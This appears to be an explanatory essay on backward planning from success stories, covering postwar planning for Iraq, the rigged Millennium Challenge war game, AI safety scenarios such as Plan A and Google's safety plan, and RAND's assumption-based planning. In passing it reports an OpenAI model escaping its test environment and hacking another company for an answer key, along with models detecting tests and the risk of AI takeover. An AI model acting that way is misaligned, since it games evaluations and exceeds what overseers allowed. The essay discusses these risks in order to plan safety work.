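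The invasion plan of 1998 called for 400,000 troops. By 2002 planners had cut the force dramatically, in line with Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's preference for small, fast operations. President Bush had his first major briefing on the postwar period in January 2003, about two months before the invasion. That month officials approached Jay Garner, a retired general, to run the postwar administration, and he put his staff together in four or five weeks. When he briefed the president nine days before the war, nobody asked a question. General Tommy Franks, who now led Central Command, told the deputy secretary of defense to handle the aftermath while he handled the war.

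Officials made three large assumptions about the aftermath:

- Iraqi police and army units would soon take over the job of keeping order.
- Iraqi oil revenue would pay most of the costs.
- American troop numbers could fall to about 30,000 by September 2003, four months after the main fighting ended.

Officials had plenty of warning that events might go differently. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Army War College and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the armed forces, all described the likely difficulties. An intelligence assessment from January 2003 said that members of Hussein's party might wage a guerrilla war against the new government. Officials largely ignored these warnings, although they did prepare for a humanitarian disaster that never came.

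American troops arrived in Baghdad without training in setting up police forces or courts, and looting broke out. The agreed policy had been to share power immediately with an interim Iraqi authority. At a lunch on 6 May, Bush gave Paul Bremer, Garner's replacement, wide discretion. Bremer dropped the policy and ruled by decree. Later that month he disbanded the Iraqi army, which was supposed to help keep order. The US government's inspector general for reconstruction later found that there had been no well-defined "Plan B". Five years after the invasion, the United States still had more than 100,000 troops in the country.

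All three assumptions were load-bearing, meaning that the failure of any one would force a major change of plan. RAND had already developed a method for finding such assumptions, called assumption-based planning. The three assumptions also depended on one another. If nobody keeps order, saboteurs can blow up pipelines and troops can't go home.

To see how much this matters, suppose that Iraqi forces have a 70 percent chance of keeping order. If they do, the oil money and the troop cuts each have an 80 percent chance of working out. If they don't, each has a 10 percent chance. The figures are invented, but they give a 24 percent chance that all three assumptions fail:

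0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243

A planner who knew only the separate chances of failure (30, 41 and 41 percent) and multiplied them would put the chance of complete failure at 5 percent. That estimate would be too low by a factor of nearly five, and complete failure is the case a fallback plan is meant to cover.

### Games that the planners could not lose

War games could have exposed these problems, but most of those held in 2002 stopped too soon or did not let the Americans lose.

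In one series of war games, US forces overthrew the government of Nair, a fictional country that combined features of Iran and Iraq. Huba Wass de Czege, a retired brigadier general who took part, complained that the games ended when American control looked like a matter of time. The players thought they had won by then, though the enemy might not have considered itself defeated, and they never played through the months when an occupying army has to run a city.

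Millennium Challenge, held that summer, was far bigger. It cost $250 million, involved more than 13,000 people and was meant to test whether the United States could defeat a major country in the Middle East. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent his orders by motorcycle so American electronic surveillance could not pick them up. When the invasion fleet gathered, he struck first, destroying 16 warships with cruise missiles and explosive-laden speedboats.

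The organisers stopped the game and restored the fleet. That was defensible, because many people were taking part and there was still much to try out. But they also told Van Riper to reveal where some of his units were and to switch off his air defences so that American troops could land safely. He quit, and said the exercise had been scripted almost entirely to ensure that the United States won.

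A climate model that can't find a route to its target stops and gives no answer. The organisers of Millennium Challenge got a similar result when 16 ships sank in the exercise, and they changed the rules until the plan could succeed. Officers could still learn from the rest of the exercise how their equipment worked, but its outcome was no longer evidence that the plan would work.

This was an old habit. A 1971 review of army education had called such exercises "generally euphoric" because the US Army always won with relative ease.

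### Which end did they start from?

Tierney thinks the planners for Iraq worked forward, concentrating on the first battles, which they could picture clearly, and hoping the rest would follow. He recommends that planners "reverse engineer" victory instead. Before invading, officials might have imagined Iraq in 2006 as a reasonably stable and democratic ally, then asked what had to be in place one month, six months and a year before that, and which American resources each step required.

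He expects this to focus discussion on the hardest part of the war. If planners can't find a believable path back from the end state, they may need to reconsider the war itself. In principle, then, planners using his version can conclude, like Aristotle's doctor, that nobody can achieve the goal.

Some officers defend the neglect of the aftermath. They argue that war is so unpredictable that planners should spend their limited time on the opening phase and stay flexible. One member of the invasion staff said that only a fool would weaken the war effort to prepare for postwar conditions that might never occur. Tierney replies that armies are too large to improvise well. US forces took years to adapt to the Iraqi insurgency, and because this was a war of choice, planners had time to prepare. His argument is stronger, because governing Iraq was always likely to be harder than defeating its army.

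But Monk describes the same planning culture as working backward throughout. He says officers started from an end state, which in practice they placed at the close of major combat, when the enemy's army is beaten. They treated everything before that point as preparation and everything after it as recovery.

The two descriptions are compatible because they assume different end states. Planners took the fall of Hussein's government as their goal, organised the troops, ships and supplies it required, and achieved it within weeks. They had reasoned backward competently from that goal, but their plan covered only part of what a stable Iraq required. Tierney's advice then amounts to planning from an end state further in the future.

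His own example leaves doubt about whether that would have been enough. He reasons that a representative government in 2006 requires national elections in 2005. Iraq held two national elections in 2005 and had an elected government by the middle of 2006, but sectarian killing reached its height that year. A planner working back from a stable democracy will include elections because stable democracies have them, but holding them on schedule did not make Iraq stable.

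Tierney also supports his proposal with backward induction, the standard way of solving games in which players take turns. This differs from planning from a desired end state, because the planner starts from every possible ending, including the bad ones, and asks what the other side would choose. Suppose an invader picks a small or a large force and the population then decides how to respond. The numbers give the value of each outcome to the invader.

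| | People accept the new government | People rebel |
|---|---|---|
| Small force | 10 | −10 |
| Large force | 4 | −4 |

Suppose people would rebel against a small force, which can't protect them, but accept a large one. Backward induction compares the resulting payoffs, −10 for a small force and 4 for a large one, and recommends the large force. A planner who works back from the best ending, a small force and no rebellion, will send a small force and get −10.

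Tierney accepts that reverse engineering could suffer from the same overconfidence as other planning. He suggests having separate teams plan forward and backward and then combining their routes. Desert Crossing supports keeping the forward team, because its players started from Hussein's fall, asked what might follow, and foresaw more of the trouble than the people planning for victory.

### Why the aftermath looked easy

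Rapport (2012), in *The Long and Short of It*, asks why American leaders misjudged the postwar period so badly and considers several ordinary explanations: the future is hard to predict, resources spent on the aftermath would have left fewer for the invasion, institutions had their own biases, and civilians and officers disagreed.

He finds all of these plausible but insufficient, because they don't explain what the leaders believed. Bush and Rumsfeld were optimistic about the late stages of the war and much less so about combat. General friction or a shortage of time could explain a thin plan for the aftermath, but it doesn't obviously explain why people who were worried about the fighting produced an optimistic one.

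Rapport's explanation comes from *construal level theory*, a psychological account of how people think about distant things. Trope and Liberman argue in *Temporal Construal* that people represent distant events by a few abstract features that seem to capture their essence, and near events by concrete details. Someone who agrees in January to speak at a conference in November thinks about the honour and the interesting city, but by the last week of October is thinking about the slides and the flight at six in the morning. As an event gets closer, people thus shift from asking whether the outcome is desirable to asking whether it is feasible.

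Rapport applies this to the order of steps in a plan. He argues that when leaders think about the end of a sequence, they focus more on the appeal of the goal than on the difficulty of reaching it, so they underestimate costs and risks. If that is right, end-state planning could make the error worse, because people begin with the part of the plan they judge least carefully. This is an inference from Rapport's argument and he did not test it, though Baker uses his work to make a similar argument.

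But Tierney uses the same theory to argue for starting at the end. He thinks planners are careless about the distant future because their picture of it is vague, and that mapping it in detail would make them ask practical questions. The disagreement is about how detail affects planners. A timetable for recruiting, paying and training 50,000 police officers would probably make them think about feasibility, but a detailed description of a grateful, peaceful country might only make success seem more likely, as the experiments on vivid stories suggest.

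Iraq fits Rapport's theory imperfectly. Officials prepared for the worst humanitarian outcome and the best political one, although a food or refugee crisis would also have come late in the war or after it. Tierney has an explanation that doesn't depend on how far off the events were. The Bush administration and much of the army disliked *nation-building*, the use of troops to stabilise and reconstruct another country. That dislike gave confident leaders a reason to believe that Iraq would not need nation-building, whereas they had no similar dislike of feeding refugees.

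Johnson and Tierney (2011) offer a third explanation. Leaders weigh their options fairly carefully while they are still deciding whether to fight, but once they believe war is coming, they turn to carrying out the plan and become more confident that it will work. The shift from the cautious war game of 1999 to the optimistic plans of 2002 fits this explanation well. It fits construal level theory less well, at least in its simplest form, because the aftermath should look harder as the war approaches. Rapport could answer that the aftermath is still the last step in the sequence. The comparison between 1999 and 2002 is also weak, because the president, the defense secretary and the general at Central Command had all changed.

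The evidence for the theory looks weaker now than when Rapport used it. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the experimental literature, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and argued that earlier work had substantially overestimated both the effects and the evidence for them. Rapport may still be right about Bush and Rumsfeld, whose optimism is a matter of record, but there is less reason to expect the same pattern from other planners.

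### How much can a few wars show?

In a later book, Rapport applied the theory to Germany, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. These wars differed in the enemy, the decade, the size of the force and the people in charge, and four cases are too few to separate the influence of distance from these other differences. Distance also doesn't always lead to neglect. The US Army opened a school for military government in 1942, three years before Germany surrendered.

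Scholars also chose to study the planning for Iraq because they knew how the war had turned out. Anyone who searches the files of a failed war will find ignored warnings, but the files of successful wars may contain just as many. If nine in ten war plans neglect the aftermath, about nine in ten failures will show neglect even if neglect has no effect on the outcome. Tierney cites Bradford Lee's finding that the United States had considerable difficulty planning the end of its wars from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. It won several of those wars, so neglect can't be the whole explanation for failing to secure the peace.

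Institutional problems would have damaged any plan, whether planners worked forward or backward. In a history of the planning at Central Command, Hooker describes leaks to the press, unrealistic proposals from policy advocates in Washington, and time lost because senior officials had conflicting assumptions. The Defense Department took charge of the aftermath but lacked much of the civilian expertise it needed. Then Bremer abandoned the political plan within weeks of the invasion. Nobody knows how well a plan made by Tierney's method would have worked under the same conditions.

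The warnings and briefings on record are strong evidence that planners ignored known dangers. There is much weaker evidence on whether the direction of planning mattered, because no one has compared similar operations planned forward and backward.

### A country without problems

The army manual that Baker examined includes a model end state for an imaginary country called Newland. Newland is a friendly democracy that no longer oppresses its people, threatens its neighbours or shelters terrorists. Its armed forces serve society, its police keep order, and the world's democracies support it.

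Baker objects that Newland has no problems. No real country is like that, least of all just after a war, and officers who train on such examples learn to confuse an ideal with something they can achieve. He would keep the ideal as a *vision*, a distant guide to direction, and plan for a *target state*, a nearer situation that includes the problems planners expect to have by then.

Choosing a plan then means choosing which problems to live with. In 2003 Rumsfeld and Franks stopped the flow of additional troops into Iraq, although planners had foreseen a need for them. In Baker's view, they effectively accepted fragile security to avoid the expense and political burden of a large occupation, apparently without seeing this as a choice. If they had been required to write "few troops, weak security" in the description of their goal, they would at least have had to defend it.

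Baker points out that some problems come in pairs, and solving one causes the other. Analysts in the Defense Department want easy access to information, while security managers want to restrict it. A plan for perfect access leads to a leak, and the plan made in response locks everyone out. If planners define the end state only by the current problem, they will keep alternating between the two.

In *The End of End State*, Davis (2015) focuses more on political leaders. He argues that they have to accept ambiguity and stay flexible, whereas military planners try to remove every ambiguity before they begin. He thinks the armed forces took most of their planning vocabulary from small-unit fighting, where a platoon can capture a hill and be done. A president asked to define the end state of a dispute with a rival power can't name a comparable point at which the dispute is over.

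A related dispute concerned *effects-based operations*, in which planners decide what effect they want on the enemy's behavior and work back to the actions that should produce it. For example, planners who want a regime to give up a province might reason that it would do so if its generals lost touch with the front, and so bomb the telephone exchanges. That plan could fail if the generals sent messages by motorcycle, as Van Riper had. In August 2008 General James Mattis, who led US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that had run Millennium Challenge, told his staff to stop using the concept. He argued that it required an unattainable knowledge of the enemy and assumed that people and societies react predictably.

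Its defenders, many of them in the air force, replied that Mattis had condemned an over-engineered version of a sound idea. They argued that commanders should know what a bombing raid is for before they order it, and that air planners had used this kind of reasoning successfully against Iraq in 1991. Watson, in *Reiterating Tell Me How It Ends*, defends end states on similar grounds. A government that has specified the conditions it wants, beyond winning or losing, is less likely to fixate on a single instrument such as military force, and can look for other ways to achieve them.

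Mattis objected to planners' confidence that their actions would produce the intended effects, while the defenders praise starting with the question of what end state is wanted. A planner can ask that question and still doubt that the planned actions will lead there. That is hard in a system that rewards officers for detailed plans, and Mattis was probably right to worry about how staffs used the idea in practice.

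The malaria charity's success story ended in a district much like Newland, with no problems left. A target state in Baker's sense would also include people losing the partial immunity that came from repeated infections, donors turning to other diseases, and travellers still bringing the parasite in from neighbouring districts. Somebody has to find these imported cases before they spread, so even the vaccine story needs the health workers and surveillance that the staff had crossed off their list.

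## How have success stories been used in planning for advanced AI?

People who work on AI safety rely on imagined successes because they have no real ones to study. A malaria charity can read about earlier campaigns, but nobody has yet built an AI system far more capable than people. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing strategies against several plausible futures, since neither expertise in AI nor forecasting gives reliable predictions here. The lack of history is also an objection to the method. When two researchers urged the field to write down its "theory of victory", a reader replied that armies base such theories on what failed in past wars, and AI planners have nothing comparable. An AI success story could therefore contain an impossible step that planners have no past cases to check against.

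### Stories for comparing research

Researchers who work on *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue what people want, often say they are working toward "safe AI" while picturing quite different outcomes. In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, tried to clarify these differences by comparing five success stories he had heard over the years.

| Story | What happens | Difficulty of making the AI safe | Lead needed over rivals | Needs strong global coordination |
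|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | An independent AI takes over and runs the world by human values | Very high | Large | No |
| Pivotal tool | A limited AI performs one decisive task, then waits for instructions | Medium | Large | No |
| Corrigible contender | An AI follows its users' wishes and holds its own against other AIs | High | None | No |
| Interim improver | Limited AIs cure diseases while countries hold back stronger ones | Low | None | Yes |
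| Research assistant | AIs help a leading project to extend its lead or improve safety | Low | Small | No |

No story is easy in every respect. The interim improver requires little engineering but a great deal of diplomacy. The research assistant looks easy throughout only because its story covers just the preparation for one of the others. Dai also noted that an obedient tool depends much more than a sovereign AI on its users' good judgment.

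The comparison is useful even to someone who believes none of the five stories, because it shows what a piece of research is for. One reader thought most technical work was at too early a stage to belong to any one story and could contribute to most of them. If so, much of it resembles the charity's health workers, who helped on nearly every path.

*What success looks like* (2022), by Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, describes six scenarios and comments on how plausible each one is. In one, alignment turns out to be easy. In another, the first very powerful AI happens to be well behaved. In a third, a finance company's AI crashes the stock market, and governments then regulate AI much as they regulated nuclear power. The other three involve, respectively, many safeguards working together, cooperation between the United States and China, and a huge government project that gets far enough ahead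 that it can be cautious.

They also listed what might help bring about each scenario. Red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, appear in three of the six lists. Treaties, domestic laws, diplomacy, auditing firms, standard tests and security clearances each appear in two. Counting appearances is a crude version of adding up an action's value over the paths. It's crude because remarks such as "somewhat unlikely" don't establish how much weight a scenario deserves, and because a place on the list shows only that red teams fit the story, when they might make very little difference to how it ends.

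### Success without the good choices

Hobbhahn and colleagues quote Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who thought a convincing picture of a good transition to advanced AI would be "easily worth billions of dollars". Karnofsky later wrote two success stories, in which a leading AI company and an organisation that sets standards make a long series of good decisions.

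In 2023 he argued that success might come without them. Borrowing a phrase from Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", he asked what would happen in a future with minimal dignity, where the AI safety field hardly grows and discovers nothing surprising. He still put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent.

Karnofsky's reasoning begins with AI systems roughly as capable as people. Aligning these might be easy, or companies might manage it with measures already known in 2023, such as training some AIs to report on others. Well-behaved systems could then greatly outnumber badly behaved ones. People could use them for safety research, for gathering evidence of danger, or for finding security holes before anyone exploits them. Karnofsky granted that AI might surpass human ability too quickly for any of this. He also pointed out that most successful human efforts, including the eradication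 of smallpox, look like a "dumpster fire" from close up.

Someone who works backward from a story full of wise decisions will put their effort into getting those decisions made, perhaps by winning influence at the leading company. But if a good part of the chance of success lies in worlds where the decisions are poor, modest improvements to security, monitoring and standards deserve more effort than this planner would give them. Karnofsky drew roughly this conclusion, and added that good relations with regulators and the public would matter too.

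Little supports the 10 percent figure. Karnofsky called his picture of success vague and expected many readers to find it wishful, and people who have just imagined a success tend to overestimate its likelihood. But he only needed to support the fairly modest claim that failure isn't close to certain when people behave badly.

### What a written scenario can catch

The best recent defence of the method is *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It asks anyone with a policy proposal to test it by writing a plausible scenario in which the policy makes things better. If they can't write one in which the policy solves the hard problems, that is "a big red flag". For example, many people want the United States to beat China to human-level AI, but few have said what it should do with a one-year lead.

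The group's most persuasive evidence is its own experience. While drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause, the writers noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it and changed their present priorities to match. Here backchaining worked as it should, by revealing a necessary step that nobody had planned for.

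Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should demand a blueprint, but submitting one isn't enough to win the contract. The essay recommending "unreasonably specific" stories made a similar concession. The AI Futures Project also warns that writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they glossed over, and that anchoring on one scenario may be the biggest risk.

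Failing the test can also mislead, since the result depends on the scenario. The group describes a company that is racing a Chinese rival and whose AI may be misaligned, and finds that a law making AI developers liable for harm does nothing at the decisive moment. The group acknowledges that the same law might do a lot of good in a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that each can verify, and they delay *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario has America make only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats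 when it benefits from doing so.

Assuming that America chooses well is a sensible way to ask what good American policy would look like. It is a poor basis for deciding what to work on unless the planner then accounts for the chance that America chooses badly. Kokotajlo has put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Lawfare reports that he has already revised his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. The plan can still be useful at those odds, because it is meant to raise them by being ready when a crisis comes.

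A consultant whom the group paid to criticise drafts objected that readers can't tell which parts of Plan A its writers want and which they included for realism. The writers might, for example, see handing much of government to AI in 2040 as desirable, or just as the best anyone could get. The consultant also thought the scenario took a race with China too much for granted and so neglected domestic regulation, which would make any treaty sturdier. Kokotajlo has since said that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

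### One way to win, many ways to lose

Some people in AI safety defend success stories by arguing that humanity has to avoid every path to failure but needs only one path to success. Yet most researchers choose their projects based on stories of failure, such as a thief stealing a model or a company misunderstanding how its AI reasons, because those are easier to tell. Researchers would do better to ask what solving the whole problem would look like.

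The asymmetry is weaker than it sounds. Humanity avoids every failure exactly when it reaches some kind of success, so the two have the same probability. Following a path to success still requires avoiding every failure that could occur along it.

The argument that only one path has to work is a reason to keep several open. If three independent paths each have a 20 percent chance of working, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will. A planner who doubles the chance of one path by abandoning the other two ends up with 40 percent. The stories still need detail, because without it no one can check whether a path gets past the known dangers. The argument therefore favours several stories, each detailed enough to check, over a single elaborate one. People who make it generally accept that the field should pursue several paths.

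Paths can also share a weak point. Suppose three technical approaches each have a 40 percent chance of producing safe superintelligence, but all three are worthless if a careless developer gets there first, which has a 50 percent chance of happening. The chance of success is then

0.5 × (1 − 0.6³) = 0.39

Adding a fourth approach raises the chance of success to 0.44, while cutting the risk from the careless developer from 50 to 40 percent raises it to 0.47. Someone who studies the approaches one at a time may never compare these two options, because the careless developer is part of the background in every story.

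One reason to think about success is that a single measure can prevent several failures. Katzke and Bullock (2024), in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, compare this to chess, where beginners often find it easier to learn one solid arrangement of their pieces than to memorise every trap. A verified international halt on building stronger AI, for instance, would reduce both the risk of losing control of a new system and the risk of someone stealing it. They want planners to have a set of conditional plans rather than one story, with a different goal and strategy for each way the world might turn out. If nobody can tell which plan is best, they prefer actions that support several plans, and would commit to one plan only if few such actions exist.

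Other researchers deliberately start from failure. Suppose a bomb is about to go off near a crowd. Someone who works backward from "nobody gets hurt" may think of defusing it, realise they don't know how, and conclude that they should take a class. If they instead ask how the bomb will hurt people, they get a chain of events: the timer reaches zero, current flows, the explosive goes off, and metal flies outward and hits people nearby. Breaking any link is enough, so they can move the crowd or put a wall in the way.

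A detailed story of disaster, like a detailed success story, fails if any necessary step fails, so planners can start from a disaster story and look for a step they can prevent. It is also easier to be specific about something one expects to happen. Applying this approach to a four-step argument that AI will escape human control produced six research questions, including how to build systems that don't pursue large-scale goals and how to make alignment tolerate small mistakes.

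Breaking the chain of events in a disaster story works well as a planning method if a few stories account for most of the danger. If disaster is the default and can happen in hundreds of ways, breaking one chain is like checking ten lines of a thousand-line program and finding no bug. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how dangerous AI is by default, the question people in the field disagree about most.

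### Google's eight conditions

Google published a safety plan in April 2025. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, considers it the best that any leading AI company had produced, and lists eight conditions it depends on:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
2. Once a dangerous ability appears, there is time to work out how to deal with it.
3. Somebody can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
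4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities when they exist.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on safety research when more profitable uses are available.
7. An AI good enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to humanity.
8. Alignment is a problem that an AI short of superintelligence can solve.

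Dickens slightly overstates the case in writing that the whole plan fails if any one of these conditions does. The fifth condition is met if any one of its three alternatives holds. As a second line of defence, Google intends to limit the harm a model can do even if its training goes wrong. A sudden jump in ability would also leave less time to respond, but would not necessarily make a response impossible.

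The first condition is still unmet. Zvi, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, accepts that a company should plan mainly for smooth progress, but objects that Google's plan for a sudden jump amounts to pushing "the big red alarm button". Somebody has to decide beforehand who may push it and what happens next, because there will be great pressure not to push it.

Dickens calls Google's plan "depth-first" and wants companies to write "breadth-first" ones as well. In a breadth-first plan, one action works if condition A holds, another works without A but needs B, and a third works without either but needs C. Such a plan fails only if none of the three conditions holds, but they may well fail together, and few organisations have the resources to carry out all three actions properly.

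Dickens also suggests concentrating on whichever paths have the fewest conditions. This can go wrong, as Dickens partly admits in a footnote. A plan with eight conditions, each with a 95 percent chance of being met if the earlier ones are, has a 66 percent chance of success. A plan with a single condition that has a 20 percent chance of being met is simpler but much less likely to succeed.

The broadest plan Dickens found is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded and think catastrophe is likely by default. They start from four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, rather than from a victory. Governments might build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then agree to a halt; the United States might race ahead with a national project; governments might leave companies largely alone; or countries might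 hold one another back with threats of sabotage. For each, Barnett and Scher ask how things could still go well and which questions researchers need to answer.

Barnett and Scher favour a halt, but they reason in a different order from a success-conditioned planner. They first ask what governments might do, then choose a route, and they keep looking for good outcomes in worlds where no halt happens. Their main practical advice is to build the ability to halt dangerous work, which a government could do before deciding whether to use it.

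The philosopher Carlsmith reaches a similar position without listing scenarios. Nobody controls how hard alignment is, so the chance of avoiding disaster is a sum over the possible levels of difficulty:

P(avoiding failure) = Σ P(difficulty) × P(avoiding failure | difficulty)

He recommends whatever raises this sum most, and warns against concentrating only on the worst case. But he is also disturbed by how many plans seem to imply that everyone will die if the problem is hard, and contain nothing for those terms of the sum.

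People overlook diversifying, though it may sound obvious. BlueDot Impact (2025), which runs courses on AI safety, surveyed more than 50 plans and sorted them into routes to success. In discussions with the author, others in the field often forgot that they could combine several routes.

### The plan of 2024

The field has one success story old enough to check. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April of that year, sets out the plan for "victory" as its writer understood it in mid-2024. It had three steps:

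1. Buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise that they would stop if tests showed their systems had become too dangerous.
2. Build AI systems capable enough to speed up research two- or threefold, and keep them under control well enough to get useful work out of them.
3. Turn that work into technical and political solutions for superintelligence.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, that people could not solve alignment without AI's help, and that they could describe the problem precisely enough for AI to work on it. People acted on the plan by developing tests for dangerous abilities, working on ways to align, control and understand current models, and joining Anthropic, an AI company founded with safety as its aim. One reader objected that this was the plan of a particular circle of researchers and that others had deliberately kept pursuing different plans.

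By April 2026 the first step had gone badly. The writer, who had helped draft the original proposal for such promises, no longer expected companies to keep them. Most companies had made weaker promises than Anthropic, and Anthropic had then loosened its own. The US government had become openly hostile to AI safety, and AI was improving so fast that there was less and less time left to gain. Ambitious research programmes on understanding AI systems had not produced major results.

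*Have we already lost?* also lists things that went better than expected. Anthropic had caught up with its rivals, which few people had counted on in 2024. Simple alignment methods had kept working on more capable models, and nobody had seen an AI deliberately sabotage work inside an AI company.

Neither list is entirely one-sided. In April 2026 Anthropic was keeping its new Mythos model from the public because people could use it to exploit security weaknesses in software. Companies do sometimes hold a product back, then, though that falls well short of stopping development. On the hopeful side, the writer granted that models were getting better at noticing when they were being tested, and that methods which had worked so far might not work on future systems. Kokotajlo points to an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for an answer key. That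 wasn't sabotage of OpenAI's own research, but the simple alignment methods had not prevented it.

The second step went better than the first. The evaluation group METR found in March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete was growing exponentially, and *Have we already lost?* reports that the trend held or even accelerated over the following year. Programmers adopted AI coding assistants on a massive scale, and AI became a useful helper, as the plan assumed. But that help can also bring stronger AI sooner, which reduces the extra time the first step was supposed to provide.

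Nobody in mid-2024 could be sure who would win the American election that November, so a planner can't be blamed for failing to foresee the result. The companies' behaviour was easier to predict. Keeping a promise to stop while competitors carry on is expensive, and anyone who had considered what each company stood to gain would have thought strict promises fairly unlikely. The method may be partly at fault here, because the plan needed these promises and that could have led people to expect them. Its only fallback was for a careful company to get far enough ahead to slow down safely, which the writer describes as a distant second choice.

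The third step is stronger evidence against the way people planned. *Have we already lost?* says it received the least effort of the three, and that many people hoped to "wing it". It is the step closest to the goal, so anyone working backward from the goal would have reached it first. People seem instead to have started from what they could do in 2024, such as testing models and advising companies, and told a success story that followed from that. More backchaining would have exposed the gap at the third step, but it would not have made the companies keep their promises.

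The work on testing has kept its usefulness better than the promises it was meant to support. Governments that want to regulate AI need to know what a model can do, and so do companies deciding whether to release one.

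## How can a planner work backward and catch the errors?

A planner can start from the goal and then check the resulting plan in ways that don't depend on imagining success. The seven steps below put those checks in order. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The evidence is best for comparing a plan with similar past projects and mixed for imagining failure. Most of the other steps have hardly been tested, so the case for them rests on logic.

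| Step | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Write several success stories with different first causes | Neglecting other paths |
| 2. List each story's load-bearing assumptions, with probabilities | Judging a story by how convincing it sounds |
| 3. Check forward from the present that each step would lead to the next | Mistaking what successes contain for what causes them |
| 4. Imagine that the plan has failed, and explain why | Overconfidence, and silence about known problems |
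| 5. Look up how similar efforts turned out | Ignoring base rates |
| 6. Add up each action's effect on every path, with a reserve for unlisted ones | Choosing the best action for one story |
| 7. Decide now which events would change the plan | Treating an assumption as a fact |

### Stories that begin differently

The stories need different first causes because versions of the same story tend to fail together. The charity could write one story in which the government pays for the vaccine, one in which a foundation pays, and one in which the vaccine needs no cold storage, but all three would fail if the vaccine failed its trial. It would do better to begin one story with a vaccine, another with health workers treating fevers, and a third with neighbouring districts getting rid of malaria.

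The fault-tree experiments support this step fairly well, since people assigned more probability to causes when they were listed. The staff should write their stories separately before anyone reads one aloud, because seeing some options makes others harder to think of. They should also avoid the mistake of Tetlock's experts, who raised their estimate for each new scenario without lowering the rest. The probabilities of all the stories, of success by some other route, and of failure have to add up to one.

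### Finding the assumptions that matter

Step 2 comes from *assumption-based planning*, which RAND developed while helping the US Army with Army 21, an exercise in planning the army's doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Army 21 planners had originally extended current trends into a likely future, but trends are a poor guide in very uncertain times. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start from an existing plan and ask what it assumes.

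They look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and *vulnerable*, meaning that something could plausibly happen within the planning period to make them false. For each of these, the planner works out three things:

- A *signpost* is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening.
- A *shaping action* makes the assumption more likely to hold.
- A *hedging action* prepares for its failure.

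Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the terms with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes the guest is free, which is a vulnerable assumption for a first date but a fairly safe one for a spouse's birthday. A forecast of rain is a signpost. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs on Friday is a hedging action. The assumption most likely to ruin the evening may be one the planner never noticed making, such as that the guest likes seafood.

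To find a hedging action, planners suppose that an assumption has definitely failed and plan again from there. They treat something uncertain as settled, as in success-conditioned backchaining, but they do it to prepare for the assumption failing.

The charity can do this for both of its options. The vaccine probabilities are the ones its staff gave earlier, and the other two are new guesses.

| Assumption | Chance it holds | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
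|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: developers produce a vaccine that stops transmission | 70% | Early trial results | None the charity can afford | Rent cold storage instead of buying it |
| A: the government approves it and donors pay | 70% | No money for it in the next health budget | Help the ministry prepare its case | Choose storage that suits other vaccines |
| B: health workers stay in their jobs | 80% | More than a tenth leave in one year | Pay them on time | Train some replacements |
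| B: the medicines keep working | 85% | Patients still carry the parasite after treatment | Make sure patients finish the course | Agree on a second medicine in advance |

The last two rows are easy to forget because B has looked like the safe choice since the staff compared it with A. If its health workers leave, B does very little. The staff's estimate that B makes every path 15 percent more likely has to include that risk, or the comparison is unfair to A.

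The probabilities are an addition to RAND's method, which isn't designed to estimate how likely a plan is to succeed. With them, the planner again risks multiplying probabilities that assume different circumstances, so the planner should estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have worked.

Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders under the heading "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which tempts them to add one. He writes that planners have found some of their most critical hidden assumptions this way.

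### What is known about its results

All four of the main US armed services have used assumption-based planning, as have companies, universities and a large water district. Dewar concedes that it is hard to count the surprises it has prevented, and offers cases instead. In 1987 RAND noticed that a proposed doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the army changed the text to address this. In late 2000 a manufacturer's plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning was taken aback to hear this and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished its analysis. Dewar writes that the company was not fully prepared for the fall, though it was not entirely surprised.

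These cases show that the method finds hidden assumptions, but not that organisations using it do better. Dewar and colleagues explain that following one plan over time proves nothing unless a competing plan runs alongside it, and organisations rarely pay for two. They propose judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful, and they call theirs a success by that standard. The standard is low, since many consultants' clients would also call a workshop on imagining victory useful.

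### Running the story forward

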